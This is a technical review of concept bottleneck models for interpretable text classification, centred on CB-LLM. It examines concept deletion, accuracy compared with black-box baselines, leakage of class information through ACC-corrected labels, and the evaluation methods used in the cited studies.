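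### Removing "Overpriced" from the Yelp classifier

Sun and colleagues tried that deletion, which they call "concept unlearning". It means switching off a concept neuron or removing its weights from the final layer. They chose "Overpriced" because people in different places have different ideas of what is expensive, so a classifier might judge the quality of a business better without that concept.

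The deletion changed the prediction for 2,726 reviews in the Yelp test set from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues then used bart-large-mnli, a separate model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, to check whether these reviews really described something as overpriced. It detected the concept in 2,162 of them, or 79%. Deleting "Unappetizing food" instead changed 370 predictions from negative to positive, and bart-large-mnli detected that concept in 313 of those reviews, or 85%.

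The direction of the change proves little, since removing evidence for the negative class can only help the positive one. But most of the reviews whose predicted class changed were about price, according to the inference model. If the "Overpriced" neuron had responded to angry reviews in general, the changed reviews would have covered all sorts of complaints. In the 564 that the inference model didn't identify as being about price, either it missed the complaint or the neuron was responding to something else.

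The 79% would be easier to interpret with a comparison, because complaints about price are common in negative reviews. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the inference model finds "overpriced" in negative reviews whose predictions did not change, or in reviews whose predictions change when some other concept is deleted. If that share were 20%, the 79% would be strong evidence that the neuron's name is accurate, but a share of 70% would make it weak evidence.

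*Gated Concept Adapters* includes a control of this kind for its own classifier. For each text, the test zeroes the concept values that contribute most to the correct class, separately zeroes an equal number of randomly chosen values, and compares how far the probability of that class falls. A large difference shows that the classifier relies on the selected values. The paper adds that this does not prove each value stands for one clean concept, so a control for the name, like the one missing for "Overpriced", would still be needed.

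The study also applied the inference model only to reviews whose predictions changed. A review that complains about the price can stay negative because the food was bad too, which is what a user would want, or because "Excessive fees" still registers the complaint. The study does not separate these two cases, so it cannot show how much of the influence of price the deletion removed. "Unlearning" is also a strong word for the deletion, because the information remains in the backbone, which the deletion does not change.

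Sun and colleagues also don't report whether the new predictions are correct. If the study used CB-LLM's main classifier, most of them must be wrong according to the star ratings. That classifier gets about 98% of the 38,000 reviews in the Yelp test set right, so it makes roughly 740 errors. Even if all 740 were among the 2,726 reviews, the model had correctly classified the other 1,990 or so as negative before the deletion. The deletion would therefore have lowered its accuracy by at least three percentage points.

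That is not necessarily a failure, because the deletion was meant to ignore something that had affected the ratings. The right comparison is with the rating each customer would have given if the price had been fair, but Yelp has no such ratings. CEBaB comes closer because it contains pairs of reviews rewritten to differ in a single aspect. It doesn't cover price, but researchers could use it to test the deletion of "Unappetizing food". If the deletion works, the model's prediction for a review with bad food should move towards its prediction for the same review with no mention of the food.

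### Concepts outside the network or at its end

A Text Bottleneck Model takes its concept values from a large language model's answers to questions about the text, not from a network that it trains. Negative values are not a problem because the question defines what they mean. As in CB-LLM, a user can overwrite a wrong answer and recompute the class, but here the user can also read the question behind the number. *ClinStructor* likewise uses a language model to extract features from medical notes, but in one step instead of many rounds.

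*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a concept bottleneck for recognising hate speech and replies that counter it, criticises how these earlier systems word their concepts. Their short phrases have no common format, so one concept may name a subject or a target ("personal threats") and the next a way of writing ("irony or sarcasm"). The paper uses simple adjectives instead, partly because language models are good at judging whether an adjective fits a text. CB-LLM's AG News list has the same mixture, with "interest rates and central bank policies" beside "words related to technical devices", and it is hard to know what effect switching off the second concept should have.

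C³M has its concept layer in the same place as CB-LLM but trains all its parts together. A user who corrects a concept in C³M picks one of three values. In CB-LLM, the user has to choose a number on a scale that training never fixed, and only zero has an obvious meaning.

In all these designs, setting an activation by hand corrects one prediction but leaves the backbone unchanged, so the model makes the same mistake when it sees the same text again. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore extended the intervention into the backbone in *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention*. Their model, SparseCBM, builds on C³M and keeps its joint training. They weighted the concept loss five times as heavily as the task loss because that worked best, though the results were sensitive to this choice.

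SparseCBM then assigns each concept its own subset of the backbone's weights, using a mask that marks each weight 1 to keep it or 0 to ignore it. It estimates how much removing each weight would raise the loss, then removes those that matter least. With *K* concepts, each mask keeps at most 1/*K* of the weights, so the mask for "Food", one of CEBaB's four concepts, keeps at most a quarter. The masks can overlap, and in practice they do. In effect, each concept activation comes from its own small network, and a reader can see which weights produced it.

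When the model gets a concept wrong, SparseCBM leaves the weights alone and edits that concept's mask:

1. Compute how strongly each weight in the backbone affects the error.
2. Drop a small share of the weights now in use, starting with those that matter least.
3. Bring back the same number of unused weights, starting with those that matter most.

In tests on CEBaB, a share of 1% worked best and changed about 2% of the backbone's parameters. The edit stays in place for later texts, and both concept and class accuracy rose.

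Those gains depend on correct labels supplied during the test, because the procedure has to know when a prediction was wrong, and the model learns from these labels as it goes. Tan, Chen and colleagues reject ordinary fine-tuning on test data because it risks overfitting, but their own method also learns from that data, though with far fewer changes. The results show that small edits to a mask can incorporate corrections, but they don't measure how accurate the edited model is on texts it has never seen.

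The method may also be hard to use with a long list of concepts. With CB-LLM's 248 Yelp concepts, each mask could keep only 0.4% of the backbone, and Tan, Chen and colleagues found that pruning too much reduced accuracy for every backbone they tried. They also used small datasets, with 1,755 training reviews in CEBaB and 100 in their set of film reviews. Their largest backbone had 1.3 billion parameters, and all their backbones date from 2022 or earlier.

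### Concepts inside the network

*CLMN* (2025), a classifier that combines concepts with symbolic reasoning, argues against putting the concept layer immediately before the class, because any information the concepts don't capture is lost there, which can reduce accuracy. Two other designs take their concepts from further inside the network.

*Gated Concept Adapters* adds small readout modules to several layers of the backbone. Each module turns the hidden state of every token into a list of concept values and multiplies each value by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can suppress a concept for one token and let it through for another. A weighted average over the tokens then gives one list per layer. For each class, the classifier decides how much attention to give each layer, and the contribution of a concept value becomes

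attention to the layer × concept value × weight for the class

The classifier receives only concept values, while the hidden states pass from layer to layer unchanged. A reader can therefore see which concepts supported a class and at what depth in the network they appeared.

A concept's contribution no longer predicts exactly what deleting it will do, because the attention to each layer depends on the concept values. Setting one value to zero can also change how much the other layers count. The model starts without a list of concepts and learns its concept values from the classification task, without concept labels. Two language models then propose names for the values, and a third chooses between the proposals. Since the values can be negative, the procedure names the positive and negative ends of each value separately. A user can remove a concept such as price from the model only if one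 of the learned values happens to represent it.

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, put the bottleneck between two layers of an existing model, so that everything the later layers receive has passed through the concepts. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding network with six layers and hidden states of 384 numbers, and placed the bottleneck between the fifth and sixth layers. To represent a concept, they ran its text through the first five layers and scaled the result to length 1. The bottleneck takes the dot product of the hidden state with each of 100 such concept vectors. A fixed formula then converts these 100 values back into 384 numbers as input to the sixth layer.

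Since 100 values cannot hold all the information in 384, Bidusa and Markovitch add a short training phase they call "welding". It adjusts the later layers until the vectors inside the new model are close to those inside the original. The first five layers must stay frozen, because any change to them would change what the concept vectors measure. The concepts come from Wikipedia's category system, chosen by a search that favours those on which the texts differ most.

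The welded models came within about 0.4 percentage points of the original's accuracy on AG News, Yelp and DBpedia, and some did slightly better. They also gave the same answer as the original on 93% to 99% of the test texts. A developer could keep a classifier trained on the original model and attach it to the new one, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points. That makes this design easier to fit into an existing system than one that replaces the final layer.

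A user can intervene by multiplying a concept's value by a discount factor. Bidusa and Markovitch discount "Economy" in the Yelp model for a hypothetical user who wants recommendations regardless of cost. They print excerpts from reviews that changed from negative to positive, including one that complains about a $7.25 margarita but praises the waiter and the Caesar salad. The idea is the same as deleting "Overpriced", but the evidence is weaker. Bidusa and Markovitch present the intervention as a proof of concept and do not count how many reviews changed or how many of those were about price.

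The two interventions also differ in what they remove. "Economy" names a subject, so the discount may weaken praise for low prices along with complaints about high ones. That suits a user who doesn't care about cost. CB-LLM has separate neurons for "Overpriced" and "Great value for the price", so a user can remove the complaints and keep the praise. The user can also calculate the effect in advance, which is impossible in Concept Layers because a full network layer and a separate classifier lie between the discounted value and the class.

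## How much accuracy the bottleneck costs in text classification

Deleting "Overpriced" is only worthwhile if the classifier that contains it is accurate to begin with. The bottleneck discards whatever the concepts don't capture, but Sun and colleagues claim that CB-LLM loses almost no accuracy and comes within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. These are their results, as the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly:

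| Backbone | Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | CB-LLM without ACC | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | CB-LLM with ACC | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | Black-box baseline | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | CB-LLM without ACC | 88.69 | 93.47 | 89.46 | 98.30 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | CB-LLM with ACC | 90.72 | 97.26 | 92.61 | 99.18 |
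| GPT-2 (2019) | Black-box baseline | 91.54 | 97.62 | 94.46 | 99.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | CB-LLM with ACC | 95.94 | 98.60 | 94.71 | 99.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | Black-box baseline | 96.10 | 96.29 | 95.38 | 99.27 |

With RoBERTa, CB-LLM without ACC is less accurate than the baseline by 0.9 points on DBpedia and by 4.5 to 5.0 points on the other three datasets. ACC, which zeroes the scores of concepts written for other classes, closes most of this gap. With ACC, CB-LLM is 0.55 points behind the baseline on SST2 and AG News, 0.11 ahead on DBpedia and 0.28 ahead on Yelp.

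GPT-2 does less well, trailing its baseline by 1.85 points on AG News even with ACC, more than the 1% that Sun and colleagues claim. It misclassifies 7.4% of the articles, about a third more than the baseline's 5.5%.

### Is CB-LLM really as accurate as its baseline?

Sun and colleagues report one accuracy for each model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell a half-point difference from chance. Their earlier workshop paper, which reports the same comparison with RoBERTa on the same datasets, gives some idea of the noise. On SST2, CB-LLM was 0.55 points ahead of the baseline in the workshop paper but 0.55 points behind it in the later version. The SST2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so either gap is about ten sentences.

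*Gated Concept Adapters* reports that five training runs of the RoBERTa baseline on AG News averaged 94.84% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Its reproduced run of CB-LLM reached 94.53%, which is 0.31 points lower. Sun and colleagues published the same accuracy for CB-LLM. On the standard test set of 7,600 articles, both CB-LLM runs would have had to classify exactly 7,184 correctly, which would be quite a coincidence if the model was retrained from scratch. The reproduction may therefore not be fully independent.

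Still, the direction of the difference is consistent on two datasets. On AG News, CB-LLM with ACC scores 0.2 to 1.9 points below the baseline in both versions of the RoBERTa experiment, with GPT-2, with Gemma 2 and in the reproduction. On DBpedia it always scores above the baseline, but by 0.11 points at most. The bottleneck therefore probably lowers accuracy slightly on AG News and has no meaningful effect on DBpedia.

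These tasks are easy, however. They have between 2 and 14 classes, and the baselines already score between 92% and 99%. When accuracy is this high, a small gap can mean a large relative difference in errors. On DBpedia with RoBERTa, CB-LLM without ACC is only 0.86 points behind the baseline, but it makes about twice as many mistakes (1.69% compared with 0.83%). The tasks also suit CB-LLM's class-by-class lists of concepts. The final layer can identify a sports story mainly from the sports concepts being more active than the others.

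CB-LLM's largest gain in the table is 2.3 points, with Gemma 2 on Yelp, mostly because the baseline is poor. Gemma's baseline is the best of the three on SST2, AG News and DBpedia, but on Yelp it scores 96.29%, below two much older and smaller models, RoBERTa (97.78%) and GPT-2 (97.62%). This suggests that Sun and colleagues did not tune the Gemma baseline well for Yelp. If it had matched RoBERTa, CB-LLM's lead would shrink to 0.8 points.

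The CB-LLM paper's comparison with rival bottlenecks is weaker still. It reports that CB-LLM without ACC significantly outperforms the version trained on Llama 3's concept labels, but with RoBERTa, CB-LLM is ahead only on AG News, by 0.37 points or about 28 articles. The rival had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, and a fair test would need many more. It also seems unstable. Changing the backbone from RoBERTa to GPT-2 lowers its SST2 accuracy from 92.7% to 75.2%, while the black-box baseline loses about three points.

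### A rerun on other kinds of text

Bhan and colleagues tested their method, CT-CBM, alongside CB-LLM and C³M on five datasets, using BERT-base (2018) and DeBERTa-large (2020) as backbones. The datasets include a set of medical abstracts and LEDGAR, a collection of contract provisions.

| Dataset | Backbone | Black-box baseline | CB-LLM | C³M | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
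| AG News | DeBERTa | 92.0 | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| DBpedia | BERT | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| DBpedia | DeBERTa | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| LEDGAR | BERT | 95.6 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| LEDGAR | DeBERTa | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Movie genres | BERT | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| Movie genres | DeBERTa | 93.8 | 90.9 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| Medical abstracts | BERT | 62.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
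| Medical abstracts | DeBERTa | 62.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

CB-LLM trails its baseline in eight of the ten comparisons, ties in one and leads in one. Bhan and colleagues did not exactly replicate Sun and colleagues' experiment. They trained on only 4,000 AG News articles and gave CB-LLM 41 concepts, while Sun and colleagues used 120,000 articles and 216 concepts. The CB-LLM settings that Bhan and colleagues list also don't mention ACC. But few organisations have half a million labelled texts, so the smaller setup may be closer to ordinary use.

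The medical abstracts stand out among the five tasks because every bottleneck model loses accuracy on them, by 4.8 to 6.0 points with BERT and by 2.6 to 3.5 with DeBERTa. A six-point loss is about 170 of the 2,888 test abstracts, too many to attribute to chance. This is also the only task on which the baselines are far from perfect, so it is the only one with much room for a difference to appear.

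Legal text shows no such loss of accuracy. On LEDGAR, five of the six bottleneck results beat the baseline. This may be because the extra training on concept labels helps when there are few training texts, or because the baselines stopped learning too early. LEDGAR is also fairly easy in this form, with scores of 95% to 97%.

Bhan and colleagues cut the medical abstracts off at 512 tokens, so these results don't extend to full patient records or other long documents. There is even less evidence about texts that differ from the training data. Feng and colleagues report that BC-LLM, their search over short lists of concepts, is more robust on such data, but their experiments mix images, text and tables. I would not infer from them how well CB-LLM would, for example, classify hospital reviews after training on restaurant reviews.

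### When there are many classes

The largest losses come from tasks with dozens of classes. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, as a frozen backbone, which training did not change. Mixtral's yes-or-no answers for each concept served as the concept values. The baseline was a small ordinary classifier that took Mixtral's hidden state directly as input. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the baseline, for a plain bottleneck with a linear final layer, and for the paper's own design, LICEM.

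| Dataset | Classes | Black-box baseline | Plain bottleneck | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-50 (types of question) | 50 | 86.3 | 45.7 | 80.0 |
| Banking-77 (customer queries) | 77 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 89.3 |
| CLINC-OOS (requests to an assistant) | 151 | 85.1 | 12.4 | 76.9 |

The plain bottleneck has very low accuracy on the last two. Replacing the linear final layer with a small neural network or a decision tree gave almost the same accuracy (12.3% and 12.5% on CLINC-OOS), so the concept values themselves must contain too little information. A list of *k* yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^*k* different patterns, so 151 classes need at least eight concepts even if every answer is right and every class has its own pattern. Because real concepts overlap, a classifier needs far more than eight.

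LICEM recovers most of the loss by changing the weights for each text:

logit of class *i* for text *x* = *w*ᵢ₁(*x*) *c*₁ + … + *w*ᵢₖ(*x*) *c*ₖ + *b*ᵢ(*x*)

In CB-LLM, "Overpriced" has the same weight in every review. LICEM instead computes each weight *w* and constant *b* from the text, using an unnamed list of numbers for each concept. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a patient's review that mentions side effects but adds that most other drugs have them too. An ordinary bottleneck counts "Side effects" against the drug at full weight, while LICEM gives the concept a small weight and classifies the review as positive.

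A reader can still list the contributions and add them up, but the accuracy that LICEM recovers comes entirely from the weights and constants. De Santis and colleagues switched off the randomness in Mixtral's output, so every design received the same concept values for the same text. Even so, the plain bottleneck scored 12.4% on CLINC-OOS and LICEM scored 76.9%. The explanation shows that a concept had a large weight in a particular text, but not why.

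De Santis and colleagues also claim that LICEM matches black-box models, but this again depends on the choice of baseline. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, LICEM scores 88.4% and the baseline 86.9%. Mixtral scores 95.1% on the same reviews when asked for the sentiment, without any training on the task. A user who cared only about accuracy would choose Mixtral, which scores almost seven points higher than LICEM.

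Their results do not show that CB-LLM would fail on 151 classes. Its list of concepts grows with the number of classes, and at the 34 concepts per class it uses for DBpedia, CLINC-OOS would need 5,134 concepts. Sun and colleagues test at most 14 classes, so whether CB-LLM stays accurate with ten times as many is unknown.

### Rare labels and toxic comments

A text can also have several labels at once, as in GoEmotions, a collection of short comments labelled with fine-grained emotions such as grief and relief. The usual measure for such tasks is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages the score over all labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

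In *Gated Concept Adapters*, ordinary RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 52.3 out of 100 on GoEmotions, and the bottleneck model reached 45.9. Most of the loss was on rare emotions. When common labels counted for more, the gap narrowed from 6.4 points to 3.3. A bottleneck model may therefore perform well on average and still miss the rare complaints a company wants to detect.

The gap was smaller on toxic comments. With ModernBERT (2024) as the backbone, the F1 score for toxicity fell from 71.6 to 70.8, and macro-F1 over the labels with enough examples to test, such as insults and threats, fell from 59.4 to 57.9. These concepts get their names only after training, so the results measure only the accuracy lost by passing predictions through a narrow layer. Requiring each unit to match a name chosen in advance could lower accuracy further.

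### How many concepts are enough?

A longer list does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Bhan and colleagues use the term "completeness" for what matters instead: a list is complete if it covers nearly all the texts and lets the bottleneck model roughly match the black box. They look for the shortest such list as follows:

1. A language model, Gemma 2 9B (2024), labels the training texts with candidate concepts.
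2. Each concept gets two scores. One estimates how much the black-box classifier's predictions depend on it, and the other how accurately a simple linear rule can detect it in the hidden state. The product of the two ranks the concepts.
3. The first list contains just enough concepts for at least 99% of the training texts to express one of them. To avoid near-duplicates, the procedure groups concepts that occur in the same texts and picks from different groups.
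4. The procedure trains two models on this list. One uses only the concepts. The other also has a residual connection, an unnamed channel that leads directly from the hidden state to the class.
5. If the first model reaches 95% of the second one's performance, the search ends and only the concepts remain. Otherwise it adds more concepts and repeats the training.

The residual connection works as a gauge. If removing it hardly lowers accuracy, the named concepts already contain most of what the classifier needs.

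CT-CBM used 12 to 19 concepts per dataset and was about as accurate as C³M and CB-LLM, which used 41 to 78 in the same tests. In another experiment, on AG News with BERT, CT-CBM scored 91.1% with 12 concepts and C³M scored 90.3% with 141.

The stopping rule is lenient, though. On the medical abstracts, CT-CBM with BERT stopped at 15 concepts and scored 56.7%, six points below the black box. If the rule also held on the test set, the version with the residual connection scored at most 59.7%, since 56.7 is 95% of that. A list of concepts can therefore meet the rule and still leave accuracy well below the black box's. C³M also scored 56.7% with all 57 concepts on the original list, so adding the other 42 would probably not have helped. Either the list lacked the right concepts, or the models could not detect them well enough.

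*AnyBottle* (2026) offers similar evidence with concepts from a different source, the features of a sparse autoencoder. It selects some of these features and trains a small model on them to imitate an existing classifier, the "teacher". On AG News, with a teacher built on Gemma 2 2B, a model using about 94 concepts came within 0.2 points of the teacher's accuracy, and a linear classifier using all 31,477 features came within 0.1 points. Most of the features are evidently unnecessary for sorting news into the dataset's four categories.

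But the teacher scored only about 90.5%, well below the 95% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The gap is larger for a second teacher, built on Gemma 3 1B (2025). A bottleneck with thirty concepts beat this teacher by 0.8 points, with an accuracy of 70.5%, while a linear classifier on 9,710 features reached 88.3%. Matching a weak teacher shows that a bottleneck can copy a model, but it is little evidence of how much accuracy a user gives up.

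### The effect of training, labels and sparsity

How the backbone is trained can matter more than the design of the concept layer. On GoEmotions, *Gated Concept Adapters* compares three versions of its model that differ mainly in backbone training. Macro-F1 was 38.0 with a frozen pretrained RoBERTa and 45.9 when the backbone and concept modules were trained together. The best version started from a RoBERTa already fine-tuned on the emotion labels, froze it and then trained the concept modules on top. It scored 50.9, only 1.4 points below the ordinary model. On AG News, the same method scored 95.1%, slightly above the baseline's 94.8%.

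A control with the same modules but without the extra losses that encourage distinct concepts had a macro-F1 of 45.1, no better than the full model's, so those losses do not explain the drop in macro-F1 on GoEmotions. The drop more likely occurs because the backbone has to learn the task through a narrow layer, which would also explain why fine-tuning the backbone beforehand helps so much.

This may partly explain why ACC makes such a difference to CB-LLM, whose backbone never trains on the classification loss. Since ACC puts class information into the concept scores, training on those scores is closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

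Wrong concept values lowered CT-CBM's accuracy by a little over one point on two datasets. When Bhan and colleagues corrected the concept activations at test time, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News, above the black box's 91.0%, and from 92.7% to 94.0% on movie genres.

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to whether concept neurons detect the concepts they are named after, because models with much worse concept detection can be just as accurate. Bhan and colleagues also trained CT-CBM on a set of concepts and labels that needed only one query per text, instead of one for each pair of text and concept. On AG News, the F1 score for detecting concepts dropped from 74.5 to 52.1, while classification accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.1%.

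Sparsity lowers accuracy mainly when the concept labels are uncorrected. In the workshop version of CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues found that without ACC, the sparsity penalty on the final layer's weights lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three datasets and by 0.9 points on DBpedia. With ACC, the penalty made almost no difference, as with GPT-2. One plausible reason is that uncorrected scores spread the evidence for a class over many concepts, including some written for other classes, so a sparse layer has to discard part of it. After ACC, a few of the class's own concepts may be enough to identify it.

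If accuracy is still too low, a developer can keep an unnamed channel in the finished model. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* describes this as a way to avoid naming and labelling everything that matters. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* rejects such channels for image classifiers because they make predictions harder to interpret, and instead trains the final layer to imitate a black-box teacher. This training can help the layer use its concepts better, but it cannot recover information the concepts never captured, as with the yes-or-no answers on CLINC-OOS.

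## Whether a concept neuron carries only what its name says

CT-CBM classified news articles slightly better with a set of labels that made its concept detection much worse. A final layer can evidently classify well even when the neurons' activations don't match their names. One reason is leakage, where a concept neuron carries information beyond what its name describes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of training on concept labels.

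If CB-LLM's explanation for a negative review lists "Overpriced" first, a reader will conclude that this neuron pushed the prediction towards negative and that the review complains about the price. The linear final layer guarantees the first conclusion, because the neuron's contribution is a term in the sum that decides the class, but it provides no evidence for the second. If someone swapped the names "Overpriced" and "No valet service" in the finished model, every activation, weight, contribution and prediction would stay the same, but the explanations would be wrong.

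### How researchers found the problem

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* uses knee x-rays to compare models that have only one of the ten concepts with an "oracle" that receives only the true value of that concept. With joint training of concept and grade, the one-concept models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. A neuron that carried only its concept should not beat the oracle by that much. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single neuron could provide most of the whole layer's accuracy.

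Models that learned the concept first and the grade afterwards, as CB-LLM does with its own concepts and labels, stayed much closer to the oracle, with errors of 0.56 to 0.76. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even with sequential training. They trained one network on two concepts for images of handwritten digits, "this is a four" and "this is a five", and a second network to decide from those two values whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a four or a five, so both concepts were always false and the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

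This is possible because the values are degrees of confidence. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so the first network might output, say, 0.04 for a nine and 0.001 for a zero. Both mean "not a four", but the second network can use the difference to infer something about the digit's shape. CB-LLM's activations are also graded, so they can carry extra information in the same way.

Converting the values to yes or no removes only part of the leakage, because many yes-or-no values together can still reveal a lot about an image, even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also made up 100 meaningless concepts, each defined by a random boundary through the space of images. A classifier told odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy using the yes-or-no values of these concepts, 92% using the graded values, and 99% using the pixels themselves.

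Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had neurons for only two of the facts. Those two facts settle the answer only when they agree, so knowing them allows at most 75% accuracy. With joint training, the model exceeded 90% because its two neurons also carried information about the third fact.

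C³M trains its concepts and classes together, so its classification loss favors neurons that carry any information useful for classification, even information their names don't describe. CB-LLM's concept neurons aren't trained on that loss, so any such information in them more likely comes from the concept labels.

### How ACC can put the class into the labels

Take two invented reviews of the same restaurant. Both praise the lobster and attack the price, in nearly the same words, but one customer gives a negative rating and the other a positive one. ACS, which sees only the text, gives both reviews about the same scores. ACC then zeroes the scores of concepts written for the other class:

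| | "Amazing flavors" | "Overpriced" |
|---|---|---|
| ACS, both reviews | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| After ACC, negative review | 0 | 0.60 |
| After ACC, positive review | 0.55 | 0 |

In the negative review, training pushes the "Amazing flavors" neuron not to activate, although the review praises the food. The zeros in the corrected labels also reveal the rating to anyone who knows which neurons belong to which class, even without the concept names, as long as at least one score is above zero.

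For a new review, the trained network can only estimate the class from the text. If training minimised the squared difference between activations and labels, the best possible activation would be

activation of concept *c*ⱼ = ACS score of *c*ⱼ (or zero if negative) × *P*(class of *c*ⱼ | text)

For a review that is 90% likely to be negative, "Amazing flavors" would get 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 and "Overpriced" would get 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. CB-LLM uses the cos cubed similarity instead, so the exact values would differ, but the labels have the same effect. The concept layer would then contain its own classifier, and the explanation would be partly circular. "Amazing flavors" would be low because the review is probably negative, and the final layer would use that low value as evidence that the review is negative.

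This argument comes from the formula, and no direct test of it on CB-LLM seems to have been published. Sun and colleagues introduced ACC to correct ACS's mistakes, such as a high score for "Great value for the price" on a complaint about a haircut, and they take the gain in accuracy as a sign that the correction works. But better labels and leaked class information would both raise accuracy, so the gain is not evidence for one over the other.

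The case for the zeros is strongest for DBpedia, where most of them are probably right because an encyclopedia entry about a company rarely expresses a concept written for plants. It is weaker for AG News, where a story about a football club's share price belongs to two subjects, and weakest for reviews, since customers often like one thing and dislike another.

ACC also doesn't erase the differences between concepts of the same class. A complaint about rude staff and a complaint about prices keep different scores, so a neuron can learn both its concept and the class. The lobster review suggests that CB-LLM's neurons do more than repeat the class. The model first classified the review as negative. After "Overpriced" was deleted, the neurons for "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" dominated the prediction, so they must have been active in a review that the model had called negative.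 This is only one example, and Sun and colleagues chose it to illustrate a success, but it rules out the extreme version of the argument.

### What the crowd workers rated

Sun and colleagues tested the names with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks. In the first task, workers saw a concept's name and the texts that most activated its neuron, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the two matched. Three workers answered each question. The comparison model was the bottleneck that Llama 3 8B had labelled.

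| Mean rating | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with ACC | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| LLM-labelled baseline | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

On three datasets, CB-LLM's neurons matched their names much better than the baseline's. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the two models tied at a rating between "neutral" and "agree". Many of DBpedia's 476 concepts must be rare or absent in the 1,000 texts that Llama labelled, so the baseline's low ratings may reflect the small sample more than the quality of a language model's labels. The main results also omit a rating for CB-LLM without ACC, the obvious way to test what ACC does to the neurons.

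In the second task, workers compared the two models' explanations for the same text, each a list of the concepts that contributed most. They rated CB-LLM's explanation clearly better in 27.7% of answers and slightly better in 22.3%. They rated the two equally good in 13.8%, and the baseline's slightly better in 13.8% and clearly better in 14.8%. These shares add up to 92.4%, but even if all the missing answers favored the baseline, it would have 36.2% to CB-LLM's 50.0%.

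Neither task can detect the leakage that ACC may cause. A neuron named "Amazing flavors" could respond to praise for the food, respond to satisfied customers in general, or follow ACC's labels.

| Review | Responds to praise for food | Responds to satisfied customers | Follows ACC's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, praises the food | high | high | high |
| Positive, does not mention the food | low | high | low |
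| Negative, praises the food | high | low | low |
| Negative, does not mention the food | low | low | low |

The texts that activate a neuron most will mainly be glowing restaurant reviews that praise the food. This holds even for the neuron that responds to satisfied customers, because people who loved a restaurant usually mention what they ate. A worker who sees only these texts would agree with the name in all three cases. The differences appear in texts that are not included in the first task, but the final layer uses the activations for every review.

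The second task measures whether an explanation looks reasonable. "Overpriced" and "Unprofessional service" look like good reasons for a negative rating whether or not the neurons detected either one in the review. Leaked class information would even make the explanations look more reasonable, since it would keep praise out of those for negative reviews.

A better study would include negative reviews that praise the food. Researchers could select reviews of all four kinds from CEBaB's hand-labelled restaurant reviews and compare a food neuron's average activation in each. If its activation stays low for negative reviews that praise the food, its name is wrong in a way that ACC would explain. Researchers could also use CEBaB's rewritten reviews to change the verdict on the service but not on the food, which should barely change a food neuron's activation.

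### Random words as a control

Replacing the concept names with nonsense also tests whether they matter. If the model is just as accurate, the names did not produce the accuracy.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to VLG-CBM, an image classifier from the same research group as CB-LLM. VLG-CBM's labels resemble ACC's. A language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for those concepts only in images of that class. In a photograph of a sparrow, the detector doesn't look for concepts listed only for gulls, so those concepts count as absent.

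De Santis, Tong and colleagues replaced the concepts for 200 bird species with nonsense phrases such as "bird pizza", each still assigned to one species. With either real or nonsense names, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the ordinary network, using one or two concepts per prediction. The researchers explain that if a concept counts as present only in images of one class, learning it is nearly the same as learning the class. When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell sharply for both kinds of names. With few concepts per prediction, the real names then did slightly better than the nonsense.

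This is the closest published test of ACC's logic, but it does not test ACC itself. VLG-CBM's labels are yes or no, while ACC keeps the graded scores within each class. Photographs also rarely show more than one bird species, whereas reviews often contain both praise and complaints. The corresponding experiment on CB-LLM would be quick, since labelling and training on SST2 together take about six minutes. Researchers could replace the 208 concepts with random phrases, keep half assigned to each class, and train the model with and without ACC. If the model trained on random phrases with ACC came close to the usual 94% accuracy, the concept names would explain little of CB-LLM's accuracy.

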